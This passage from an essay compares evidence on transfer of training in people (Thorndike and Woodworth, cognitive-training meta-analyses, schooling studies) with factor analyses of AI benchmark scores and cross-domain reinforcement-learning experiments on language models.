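A = (*K*_A + *mK*_B) / (1 − *m*²) and B = (*K*_B + *mK*_A) / (1 − *m*²)

The limits *K*_A and *K*_B are independent and vary equally across people. Both skills depend on both limits, which is why they correlate. The covariance of A and B, the average product of their deviations from the mean, is proportional to 2*m*, and the variance of each is proportional to 1 + *m*². Dividing one by the other gives

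*r* = 2*m* / (1 + *m*²)

With *m* = 0.3, this is 0.6 / 1.09, or 0.55. If practice raises A's limit enough to lift A by one unit, B rises by *m*, or 0.30.

| Explanation | What gives *r* = 0.55 | What practice changes | Gain in B per unit gain in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Loadings of 0.74 | Only what is specific to A | 0 |
| Sampling | Each test draws 55% of the elements | All of A's elements equally | about 0.55 |
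| Mutualism | Coupling of 0.3, independent limits | A's growth limit | 0.30 |

These figures depend on the third column as well as the first. Practice that raised *g* would improve B as much as A. In the sampling model, B would gain nothing if practice improved only the 25 elements unique to A, and would gain as much as A if practice improved only the 30 they share. Similarly, under process overlap, practice at mental arithmetic would help with rotating shapes only if it improved attention and not just the recall of number facts.

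Under mutualism, it matters whether practice raises a skill's limit. A course that only pushed A above its final level for a while might speed up B's growth, but both skills would later return to their final levels, which don't depend on starting levels. The help can also run only from A to B. A coupling of about 0.66 then again produces a correlation of 0.55, and a gain of one standard deviation in A raises B by 0.55 of a standard deviation, but practising B does nothing for A. Neither the correlation nor a high loading shows which way the help runs. In simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, the ability that helped the others most had the highest loading, but when they reversed the couplings, the ability that received the most help had the highest loading.

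The number of skills also matters. In the simulation with 16 abilities and couplings of 0.05, the correlations are about 0.5, close to the two-skill example. But if we raise one ability's limit enough to increase that ability by one unit, each of the other fifteen gains only about 0.17 units. Together they gain about 2.5 units, so a training study that tested only one or two of them could easily miss most of the benefit.

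## What practising one skill does for others in people

Researchers can measure how practising one skill affects another by having some people practise the first while others don't, and testing everyone on the second before and after. Psychologists have run hundreds of such experiments since 1901. They distinguish near transfer, to tasks that closely resemble the practised one, from far transfer, to tasks that share little with it. Near transfer is common. Far transfer from practising a single kind of task is small at best, although schooling seems to produce broader gains.

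### Marking words and judging areas

At the start of the twentieth century, schools claimed that their exercises improved pupils' general powers of attention and accuracy. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this claim in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. Five people practised marking every word containing both an *e* and an *s* on printed pages until they had improved considerably. Before and after practising, they also marked misspelled words, capital As and words containing other pairs of letters.

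The people who practised improved less on these tests than on the practised task, and more in speed than in accuracy. Accuracy rose most for words containing *s* and *p* or *e* and *r*, pairs that each share a letter with the practised one. Some of the gain in speed came from taking the tests twice. Eight people who did no practice took three of the tests twice and finished them 5 to 14% faster the second time, though they also missed more words.

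Practising one task can make a person worse at another, which is called negative transfer. One participant spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs, which cut his time by 30% and halved his errors. When he then marked other parts of speech, he was only 3% faster than before the practice, and his errors had risen from 15 to 50.

In the first of their three articles, Thorndike and Woodworth had six people estimate the areas of rectangles and learn the true area after each guess. Five improved more on new areas of the same shape than on areas of different shapes. The sixth had noticed a tendency to guess too low and made a habit of correcting for it, which helps with any shape.

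Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practising one task improves performance on another only where the two have identical elements. An element can be as narrow as looking for the letter *s* or as broad as correcting for one's own bias. Their theory therefore allows wide transfer if a learner acquires something that many tasks use. It has the same weakness as Thomson's sampling theory, which is that the shared elements are hard to list beforehand.

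These experiments were small, and Thorndike and Woodworth called them rough. They recognised that a correlation between two abilities does not prove transfer, but wrongly thought that a lack of correlation would rule transfer out.

### Working memory, chess and music

Working memory correlates strongly with reasoning, so researchers who hoped to improve thinking in general tried training it, typically by having people practise memory exercises for some weeks. Others have tried chess lessons, music lessons and video games.

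Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined ten meta-analyses of cognitive-training programmes, covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. Each meta-analysis had averaged the results of many studies, and theirs averaged those results in turn, which is called a second-order meta-analysis. They measured each effect as the trained group's improvement minus the comparison group's, in standard deviations of pre-training scores. They excluded studies in which people had chosen the training themselves, since children who ask for violin lessons may differ from those who don't.

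Working-memory training improved scores on memory tests (near transfer) by 0.30 standard deviations. Across all the programmes, scores on tests of abilities such as reasoning, language and speed (far transfer) improved by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, or about two IQ points.

Even that small gain depends on the comparison group. People who have just completed a training course may expect to do better, and try harder, than people who did nothing. A better comparison uses an active group, which also does something engaging and mentally demanding, such as memory exercises that never get harder. Sala and colleagues did not count watching videos as active. The table gives the far-transfer effects for all studies and for those with active comparison groups only.

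| Training | All studies | Active comparison only |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, children with learning disabilities | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Working memory, older adults | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Video games, older adults | 0.04 | −0.03 |
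| Music, children | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Exercise games, older adults | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Action games are the only case in which the effect didn't shrink, but the differences between rows deserve little weight. *Cognitive Training*, a later paper in the same debate, warns that apparent differences between programmes can be due to sampling error, and Sala and colleagues calculate that it could account for all of the variation here. Near transfer from working-memory training held up much better, at 0.24 with active comparison groups.

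Publication bias may inflate the remaining effect. The typical study had about 20 people in each group, which gives it a good chance of a statistically significant result only if the true effect is 0.8 standard deviations or more. Detecting an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to overestimate the effect. One correction is to plot each study's effect against its imprecision and extend the line to an imaginary study with no sampling error. With such corrections and active comparison groups, near transfer was still 0.19, while far transfer fell to 0.00.

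The estimate of zero is less exact than it looks. Where the correction gave no clear evidence of a benefit, Sala and colleagues generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero, which helps to explain why all ten corrected figures lie between −0.03 and 0.02. The chess figure comes from only three samples with active comparison groups, and is compatible with anything from a slight harm to a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation. Across all 134 samples with active comparison groups, the average before correction was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.07, so an average benefit of up to one IQ point is hard to rule out. Sala and colleagues nevertheless call the lack of far transfer an invariant of human cognition, although they accept that their findings strictly apply only to the programmes and populations they examined.

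They also doubt that the near transfer reflects a better memory. People may just have learned strategies that work on several memory tests. They argue that working memory correlates highly with reasoning, so reasoning should have improved if working memory had. But a third factor may explain the correlation, in which case improving working memory need not improve reasoning.

### What a year of schooling adds

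Schooling lasts much longer than any of these programmes and covers far more. People with more schooling do better on mental tests. Among subscribers to a cognitive-training programme, *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* reports that those with a bachelor's degree scored about half a standard deviation above those who had stopped at high school. Some of that gap must come from selection, because children who score well early tend to stay in education longer.

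Researchers can't randomly assign children to leave school early, so they look for situations that come close to random assignment. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people and three study designs in *How much does education improve intelligence?*

The simplest design compares people who had similar test scores before their schooling diverged. If one left at 15 and the other at 18, a gap that has opened up by middle age may be due to the extra years. This design gave an estimate of 1.2 IQ points per extra year. However, the early test is never a perfect measure of ability, and the person who stayed on may have differed in other ways, such as having more ambitious parents.

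The second design uses changes in the law. In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling by two years, but municipalities made the change at different times, so researchers could compare the army intelligence test scores of young men who had been subject to different rules. Many pupils would have stayed on anyway, so the reform added less than two years on average. Researchers therefore divide the average rise in IQ by the average amount of schooling added. If a reform adds half a year of schooling and IQ rises by one point, the estimate is two points per extra year. The method assumes that the reform affected test scores only through schooling, and the result applies only to people whom the law kept in school. The Norwegian study found 3.7 points per year, and the average across studies of this kind was 2.1.

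The third design compares children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. If a school takes children born up to 31 December, a child born that day starts a year before one born on 1 January. The two are practically the same age, but one has had an extra year of school. Researchers plot scores against age within each school year, extend the lines to the cut-off date, and treat the jump between them as the effect of schooling. A study of over 12,000 Israeli children found such a jump on all twelve of its tests, about twice the effect of being a year older. The average effect for this design was 5.2 points.

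The 5.2-point gain partly reflects tests of what schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, on which the gain was 6.2 points. On the other tests, which ranged from processing speed to reasoning and vocabulary, the gain was 3.8 points. No study in the collection checked whether gains measured this way lasted into adulthood. Gains measured from changes in the law did seem to last, with no significant decline among people tested as late as age 71.

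Averaging all three designs gives 3.4 points per year, but the range is more informative because the designs disagree so much. We also can't multiply the average by twelve years of school, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study of whether the gains add up over the years.

The 2.1-point gain from a year of school is only 0.14 standard deviations, hardly more than the 0.12 from cognitive training before accounting for comparison groups. But the schooling result is more credible, because 1.4 points remained after correcting the law-change studies for publication bias, and Norwegian conscripts had little reason to think of themselves as the trained group in an experiment. However, a year of school involves far more practice than a few weeks of memory exercises, so schooling isn't necessarily more effective per hour.

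### Better at everything or at several things

Schooling could produce these gains by raising *g* or by improving many separate skills. Most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob collected analysed individual tests, so their results could not distinguish between these explanations. The results of the study of older Scots described earlier fit the second explanation better.

Ritchie and colleagues reached that result by comparing three models. In the first, education affected test scores only through *g*. The second added direct effects of education on two tests, one of remembering a story and one of quickly matching symbols to digits. The third had only direct effects on particular tests. They ranked the models by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The third model beat the first by 19 points and the second by 10, both clear margins.

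Education had its strongest direct link with remembering a story. It had no significant direct link with repeating digits backwards, putting jumbled letters and numbers in order, or remembering a sequence of locations. All three tests involve holding items briefly in mind, which working-memory programmes try to train. An earlier study of the same people also found no relationship between their education and reaction times.

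Schooling may still have some effect on *g*. The first model fitted the data well, though less well than the third, and in the first model each additional standard deviation of schooling went with a *g* 0.15 standard deviations higher. When Ritchie and colleagues adjusted every test separately for intelligence at 11, as one of their checks, the third model's lead over the second shrank to less than two points. The safest reading is that any effect on *g* is small and that much of the gain is in particular skills. A former pupil's advantage on an unfamiliar task would then depend on how much the task uses those skills.

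### Learning to program

Programming is narrower than a school education, but advocates say it teaches people how to think. A programmer has to break a problem into parts, work out general rules and test systematically for mistakes. Mathematics and science require the same habits, so the theory of identical elements would predict some transfer.

*The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) combined 105 studies. Learning to program improved programming skills by 0.75 standard deviations and other skills by 0.47. The gain in other skills was about four times the uncorrected far-transfer average for cognitive training. Creative thinking, mathematics and people's awareness of their own thinking improved most, while literacy and school achievement improved least.

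The 0.47 figure is probably an upper estimate. Effects were significantly larger when the comparison group had received no alternative teaching, and published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. The same two problems inflated estimates of the benefits of cognitive training. Scherer and colleagues also counted improvement in any skill outside programming as far transfer, including mathematics, which has much in common with programming.

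Earlier results add to the doubt. A 1991 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that learning to program had an average effect of 0.41, but the shortest courses had the largest effects, which is surprising if people acquire a habit of thought gradually. Another meta-analysis, published in 2000, found an effect of −0.13 on creative thinking, whereas Scherer and colleagues found that creative thinking was among the skills that gained most. Learning to program probably helps with some related tasks, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

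Scherer and colleagues also describe a study of 1,251 Spanish pupils in which scores on a test closely related to programming correlated at 0.67 with problem-solving and 0.44 with reasoning. They note that such correlations are not evidence of transfer.

### Learning faster instead of doing better

Nearly all of these studies tested what people could already do, so they would have missed transfer that makes learning faster, as with the pianist learning the organ pedals. Thorndike and Woodworth recognised this possibility in 1901 but did not test for it.

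In 1999 the educational psychologists John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that the usual transfer test isolates people from books, colleagues and feedback, all of which they would use if they met a new problem at work. They thought a fairer test would give people something to learn from and measure how much they learned. They called this preparation for future learning. In one of their examples, fifth-grade pupils and college students drew up plans to protect bald eagles. Both groups did badly, so the usual test would have shown no benefit from the college students' extra years of education. But when the researchers asked what they would want to find out, the college students asked better questions, for example about the ecosystem the eagles depend on. The comparison is only suggestive, because the college students were also much older.

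Schwartz and Martin published a more careful test in 2004, with ninth-grade pupils learning statistics. Some pupils tried to invent their own way of comparing results measured on different scales, and generally failed to find the standard one. Others learned a procedure from the teacher and practised it. Later, all of them faced another such problem, but only half of each group had a worked example of the method elsewhere in the test. The two groups did about equally well without the example, but among pupils who had it, those who had tried to invent a method did better than those who had been taught one. Their earlier attempts had helped them learn from the example, so a test without it would not have shown this benefit.

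This is good evidence that ordinary tests can miss transfer, but not evidence of far transfer, because the pupils were still working on the same topic in statistics. It also limits what we can conclude from the cognitive-training studies. Sala and colleagues analysed only tests taken immediately after training, because too few studies included follow-up tests. Memory exercises could in principle help someone learn algebra more quickly a year later. These studies did not measure that, though they give no reason to think it happens.

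### Strong correlations and weak transfer

Working memory and reasoning are strongly correlated, yet training one does almost nothing for the other. We can compare that result with the accounts of *g*. With active comparison groups, working-memory training raised scores on memory tests by 0.24 standard deviations and scores on the more distant tests by 0.03, or about an eighth as much. The worked examples for a correlation of 0.55 predicted different amounts:

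| Account | Predicted far transfer from a gain of 0.24 |
|---|---|
| Sampling, if practice improves all of a test's elements | 0.13 |
| Mutualism with two skills | 0.07 |
| Mutualism with sixteen skills | 0.04 |
| Common cause, if practice improves only the specific part | 0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the observed effect runs from −0.02 to 0.07. The only prediction clearly outside it assumes that practice improves every element a test draws on. Thomson's theory is compatible with this result if people who practise memory tests improve only the elements unique to those tests. The comparison is rough because the real tests don't all correlate at 0.55.

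The result is harder to reconcile with process overlap theory, which attributes the correlations to shared processes of attention and working memory. Working-memory programmes aim to improve those processes. Either they fail, and people learn only how to handle memory tests, or the processes matter less to other tasks than the theory implies. The first is quite possible, because a few weeks of exercises may not be able to change what causes the differences between people.

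The effects of schooling fit several of the accounts. If skills help each other develop, a child who improves at many of them while they are still developing should gain more than an adult who practises one. But schooling could also produce broad gains without any far transfer. A pupil who spends years reading, calculating, writing and following explanations practises many elements, and an unfamiliar test is likely to contain some of them. The apparent general improvement would then consist of many near transfers, and would help little with a task that used none of what the pupil had learned.

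## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate even more strongly than people's scores on mental tests. A model that does well at mathematics is usually also good at programming and at answering questions about law or medicine. Researchers study this pattern with methods borrowed from psychology and, like psychologists, disagree about its causes. Unlike psychologists, they also have to account for companies building the models partly with the tests in mind.

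### Five models and three benchmarks

The method needs only a table of scores, with models in place of people. Here are five invented models and their percentage scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 80 |

Each pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7. Most researchers then look for the first principal component, the weighted total of standardised scores that captures the most variance. Since the three correlations are equal here, the weights are equal too, and the component amounts to each model's average. With *k* benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, its share of the variance is

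(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

which comes to 2.4 / 3, or 80%. Factor analysis gives a lower figure for the same table. It sets aside whatever is specific to each benchmark, so each loading is √0.7, or 0.84, and the general factor accounts for 70% of the variance.

Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable, and a component's share also depends on the number of benchmarks. With three benchmarks, the first component explains at least a third of the variance even if the scores are uncorrelated. Researchers often guard against this with parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random tables of the same size and keeps only the components larger than the random ones.

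Models A, B and C have the same average once we standardise their scores, so they have the same general score, although C is the best of the three at mathematics, A at coding and B at knowledge. If we remove D and E, which beat the other three at everything, every correlation among the remaining models becomes −0.5, so the general factor in this table comes entirely from those two models.

### Hundreds of models, one large factor

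*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied factor analysis to the test scores of models from Hugging Face, a public repository. The final version uses data from March 2024. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models, many of them near-copies of one another, and kept 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, history, general knowledge and common sense. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. For people, the comparable figures are an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 and 40 to 50% of the variance.

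Part of the difference comes from the tests. Three of the twelve were broad collections of knowledge questions, which correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, and none of the twelve measured spatial ability or short-term memory. Many were also very long, so luck had little effect on the results. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, which is still higher than in people.

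Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. The model that fitted had one narrower factor, for reading and knowledge together, plus three adjustments for pairs of tests that were especially alike. The correlations suggest that how similar two tasks look is a poor guide to how strongly models' scores on them correlate. Two sets of elementary mathematics questions had the weakest correlation in the table, 0.35, whereas a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues correlated at 0.79 with a test of European history. Correcting the 0.35 for measurement error with Spearman's formula raises it only to about 0.44.

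The pattern has survived in newer models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares how benchmarks rank the models they have in common. Across 17 benchmarks (its notes on method count 15), the median rank correlation is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, so a benchmark's subject makes only a small difference. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five shared models.

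Because of this agreement, Epoch AI publishes a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of the underlying data. The first component explains about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. For example, graduate-level science questions have a weight of 0.30, and the hardest tier of research mathematics has 0.19.

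Epoch's figure of half is well below 66%, even though component analysis tends to give the higher figure. This is probably because Epoch's data are more varied, including video, games and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job of many steps on a computer. Narrow collections of tests give much higher figures. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) finds that one component accounts for 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and finds that one factor accounts for 75%. No single percentage describes how general AI ability is, because the result depends on which tests are included.

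### The part that looks like Claude

Epoch's second component is much weaker, and is borderline by parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to agentic tasks and negative ones to vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst could not name it until a colleague said it was Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models at one end were all Claude models, and the five at the other were all from OpenAI.

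The second component is by construction uncorrelated with the first, so it measures a model's strengths and weaknesses relative to its overall level. A high score on it therefore does not mean that a model is bad at mathematics. Epoch AI thinks Claude's profile matches Anthropic's known priorities, above all agentic coding, and that the company probably made Claude this way on purpose.

A larger and more recent analysis partly supports this finding. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of these scores and predicted them from the rest. Using two factors gave the most accurate predictions, and half of the predictions from their preferred method were within 4.6 percentage points of the true score.

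The first factor again tracks overall capability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with it. Four of the five models at one end of the second factor are Claude models, and the coding and long-document benchmarks are also at that end. Competition mathematics is at the other end, as in Epoch's analysis, but so are agentic web searches, which does not fit the idea that the factor simply measures agentic skill. More than three quarters of the table's scores are estimates, so the make-up of this weaker factor is uncertain. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite other work that links the second factor to task preparation, or how much a model has trained on the kind of task in a benchmark.

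### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at how the general factor has changed over time. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover academic exam questions, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component took 90% of the variance. Krakauer then dropped the science benchmark, which left 22 models, and split them by release date:

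| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that until early 2024 every company was making its models larger and training them on more data, so the models improved at everything together, and that the companies then began to specialise.

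The fall to 64% in the last period is weak evidence about the general factor in either direction, because that period has only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few for parallel analysis. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period, which destroys any real correlation, the first component still reached 64% in about one trial in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often.

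The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on small samples of eight models and then seven. Krakauer treats it as a real divergence between companies, and his test for a turning point in early 2024 is statistically significant. But he warns that the test can confuse a change in structure with the general upward trend. Another possible explanation is that the best models were approaching full marks on the older benchmarks by then, and scores that are all close to the maximum can't correlate strongly with anything.

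Krakauer offers a second argument for specialisation. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, and he concludes that models gain one ability at the expense of another. The method produces some of this pattern. Subtracting an almost evenly weighted average from five scores leaves remainders that nearly cancel out, so their correlations must average about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and the observed average was −0.24. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests some real differences beyond the general factor.

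### What pushes the correlations up

**Newer models are better at everything.** In the invented table, D and E could be a later generation. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models released that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of the other benchmarks.

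Krakauer measured the effect of progress over time by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and analysing only how far each model was above or below it. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. With the trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations stayed positive, averaging 0.71. Progress over time therefore explains some of the general factor, but not most of it.

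Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of question, from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between scores on different kinds of question was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size.

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a proxy for model size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance shared across tasks. When Kearns included size and let scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, there were two large factors, with 41% and 36%. But using the curve without size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the split came from the curve rather than from including size. The number of large factors can evidently depend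 on whether a rise in score from 90% to 95% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

It is also unclear whether researchers should subtract the effect of size at all. If larger models do better because they have more of some general ability, removing the effect of size also removes part of that ability.

**Models learn from much the same text.** Most companies train their models on overlapping collections drawn from the internet. Two people may differ because one studied law and the other chemistry, but nearly every large model has been trained on text about both. Models then differ mainly in how much they learned from this shared data, which makes their scores on different benchmarks correlate. Krakauer points out that shared data could produce such correlations without any shared mechanism.

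**Developers aim at the same benchmarks.** A company that wants to announce a better model works on the tests that customers and journalists look at. If it can afford to improve its mathematics scores, it can probably afford to improve its coding scores too. People who practise for IQ tests don't usually have a company preparing them for every test at once.

**Benchmarks saturate.** Once the leading models score above 90%, a benchmark no longer separates them. In a sample of old and new models, this can inflate the correlations between benchmarks, because the main remaining difference in scores is between generations. In a sample of only new models, saturation lowers the correlations and hides any common factor.

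No study here corrects for all these influences at once. Krakauer corrected for date but not size, and Kearns for size but not date. After either correction, the correlations between benchmark scores are still about as strong as those between people's test scores, or stronger. A general factor of some kind therefore seems to be real, though its exact strength is much less certain.

### People and models on one scale

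The general factor among AI models may not be the one psychologists find among people. If it were, a single scale could measure both people and models. Harder benchmarks would be higher on the scale, and a person or model would tend to do well on benchmarks below their level and badly on those above it.

No single order of difficulty fits the real scores of both people and AI models. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI, in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few coloured grids, but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many AI models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

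An extension of Epoch's index from August and September 2026 deals with this by using four scales instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in different proportions, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The extension also includes nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. It predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale did.

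The best models are above every human level on scientific knowledge. They have probably passed the average person but not the experts on abstract puzzles, and they are roughly level with a skilled generalist on agentic work. A rise in one overall score would not show which of these comparisons had changed.

The evidence for using more than one scale is stronger than the evidence for using exactly four. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs produced different sets of scales until the statisticians assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently.

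An employer who learns that a job applicant can answer graduate-level physics questions can reasonably assume that she can also solve a simple visual puzzle, because people who can do the first can almost always do the second. The same inference about an AI model would often have been wrong. Correlations measured in people therefore don't justify predictions about models, however closely the general factor in models resembles the one in people.

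### One ability or many separate investments

Epoch AI describes two extreme explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes completely different work to improve. Models still get better at everything because customers want them to do many things and developers pay for the work on each.

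The history of AI has examples of both. The program AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go but couldn't do anything else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

The deep and contingent worlds can produce identical tables of scores. Suppose the one-factor model fits the scores, and the common part has 2.7 times the variance of each specific part. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 2.7 / 3.7, or 0.73. In the deep world, the common part is the model's general ability. In the contingent world, it could be the developer's budget, divided evenly among separate projects on mathematics, coding and everything else. A company with twice the money gets better results on every project, even though no project helps another. Thomson used dice to show much the same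 thing about human test scores.

They differ in what happens next:

| Situation | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| A developer works only on coding | everything improves or nothing does | only coding improves |
| A new benchmark tests something no developer prepared for | models with high general scores do well | general scores are little help in predicting the results |
| Developers concentrate on different things | their models still have the same profile | each developer's models have their own profile |
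| Developers run short of money for specialised data | progress in one area still carries over to others | neglected abilities stop improving |

Claude's distinctive profile fits the last column better, since Anthropic invested in agentic coding without its models becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch calls this only a bit of evidence, which seems right for a component of borderline significance. Epoch gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. If coding practice improved everything, much of that spending would be unnecessary. But the spending isn't conclusive either, because developers might buy the data and also find that its benefits spread widely.

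Some evidence suggests that unequal preparation hides a common ranking of models across benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares how models rank on two benchmarks of mathematical word problems. The two rankings differed considerably at first, but agreed much better after every model had received some training on each benchmark before the test. In the deep world, the explanation could be that training reduced the differences in preparation and revealed the models' underlying ability. The contingent world could also explain the result, because the two benchmarks test closely related skills and a developer that had invested more in mathematics would do better on both.

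Epoch AI proposes a more direct test, finding an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders can't see what the models trained on, so it is hard to know which benchmarks count as unusual. The choice of benchmarks is also skewed, because those on which the best models do badly tend to attract the most attention.

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) also shows that an analysis of benchmark results can't detect an ability that no benchmark draws on, or one in which the models hardly differ. If every large model understood written instructions equally well, for example, that ability wouldn't contribute to any correlation, even though it might be the main reason they can all attempt an unfamiliar task.

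The truth is probably somewhere between the two worlds, with some kinds of training carrying over to many other skills and others to hardly any. The difference between the worlds matters a lot for juggins's argument. In the deep world, a model that had mastered enough tasks would skip many of the failures on the next one. In the contingent world, its high scores would mostly reflect failures that developers had already worked through one skill at a time, and a new skill would take about as many failures as the last. To find out which world is closer to the truth, someone has to train a model on one skill and test it on the others.

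## What training on one skill does for others in AI models

Researchers can isolate the effect of training on one skill more cleanly in a model than in a person. They copy a model, train one copy on skill A, leave the other alone and test both on skill B. Because the copies start with identical weights, a gap between their scores can't come from differences in talent or upbringing, as it could with two children.

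A gap between the trained and untrained copies shows that the training had an effect, but not that practising A caused it. Unlike people on a memory course, a model won't try harder because it expects to improve. But training on A can teach it things that have little to do with A, such as how to format an answer so that the scoring program can read it. Most of the studies below compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so they don't rule this out.

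### One domain at a time

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used RL to train models from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They collected questions in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting a program's output without running it) and tables. For each domain, they trained a separate copy on 3,000 questions and tested it on all six domains.

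Mathematics, code and science scores rose readily even when the model had trained on a different domain, while scores in logic, simulation and tables rose mainly after training on the domain being tested. Training on other domains also helped less with harder tasks. Short programming exercises and easier mathematics gained from it, AIME problems and harder programming gained much less, and the hardest tasks, including ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles, gained almost nothing. The researchers kept the version of the model from each run that had the best average across all the tasks, which probably makes transfer look slightly better than it was.

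Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to pretraining, the original training on huge amounts of text. That text included plenty of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training could bring out those skills, but it gave the models much less practice at the other three.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the size of the gains in a similar experiment. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics, science, assorted puzzles, or logic problems about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

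| Test | Gain from training on the same domain | Average gain from training on the other three | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 21.1 | 82% |
| Science | 27.3 | 13.6 | 50% |
| Puzzles | 26.7 | 3.2 | 12% |
| Logic | 76.6 | 8.5 | 11% |

The copy that practised only knights-and-knaves puzzles gained 24 points in mathematics, almost as much as the copy that practised mathematics. It seems more likely that the model could already do much of the mathematics, and that any of the four courses helped it to show this, than that the gain came from transfer. Transfer would mean that the puzzles taught mathematics almost as well as practising mathematics did.

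Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used *Reasoning Gym*, a library of programs that generate problems and check the answers, to train a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on algorithmic tasks. Its algebra score rose from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. Training on games raised the algebra score by 22 points, although the model made little progress at the games themselves.

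### When almost any training helps

Elicitation is training that brings out an ability the model already had. Sometimes it only improves the form of the model's answers. The science test used by Yang and colleagues offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Their model scored about 10% before training on mathematics and 20% after. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give its answers in the required form, so the rise is little evidence that training on mathematics taught it any science.

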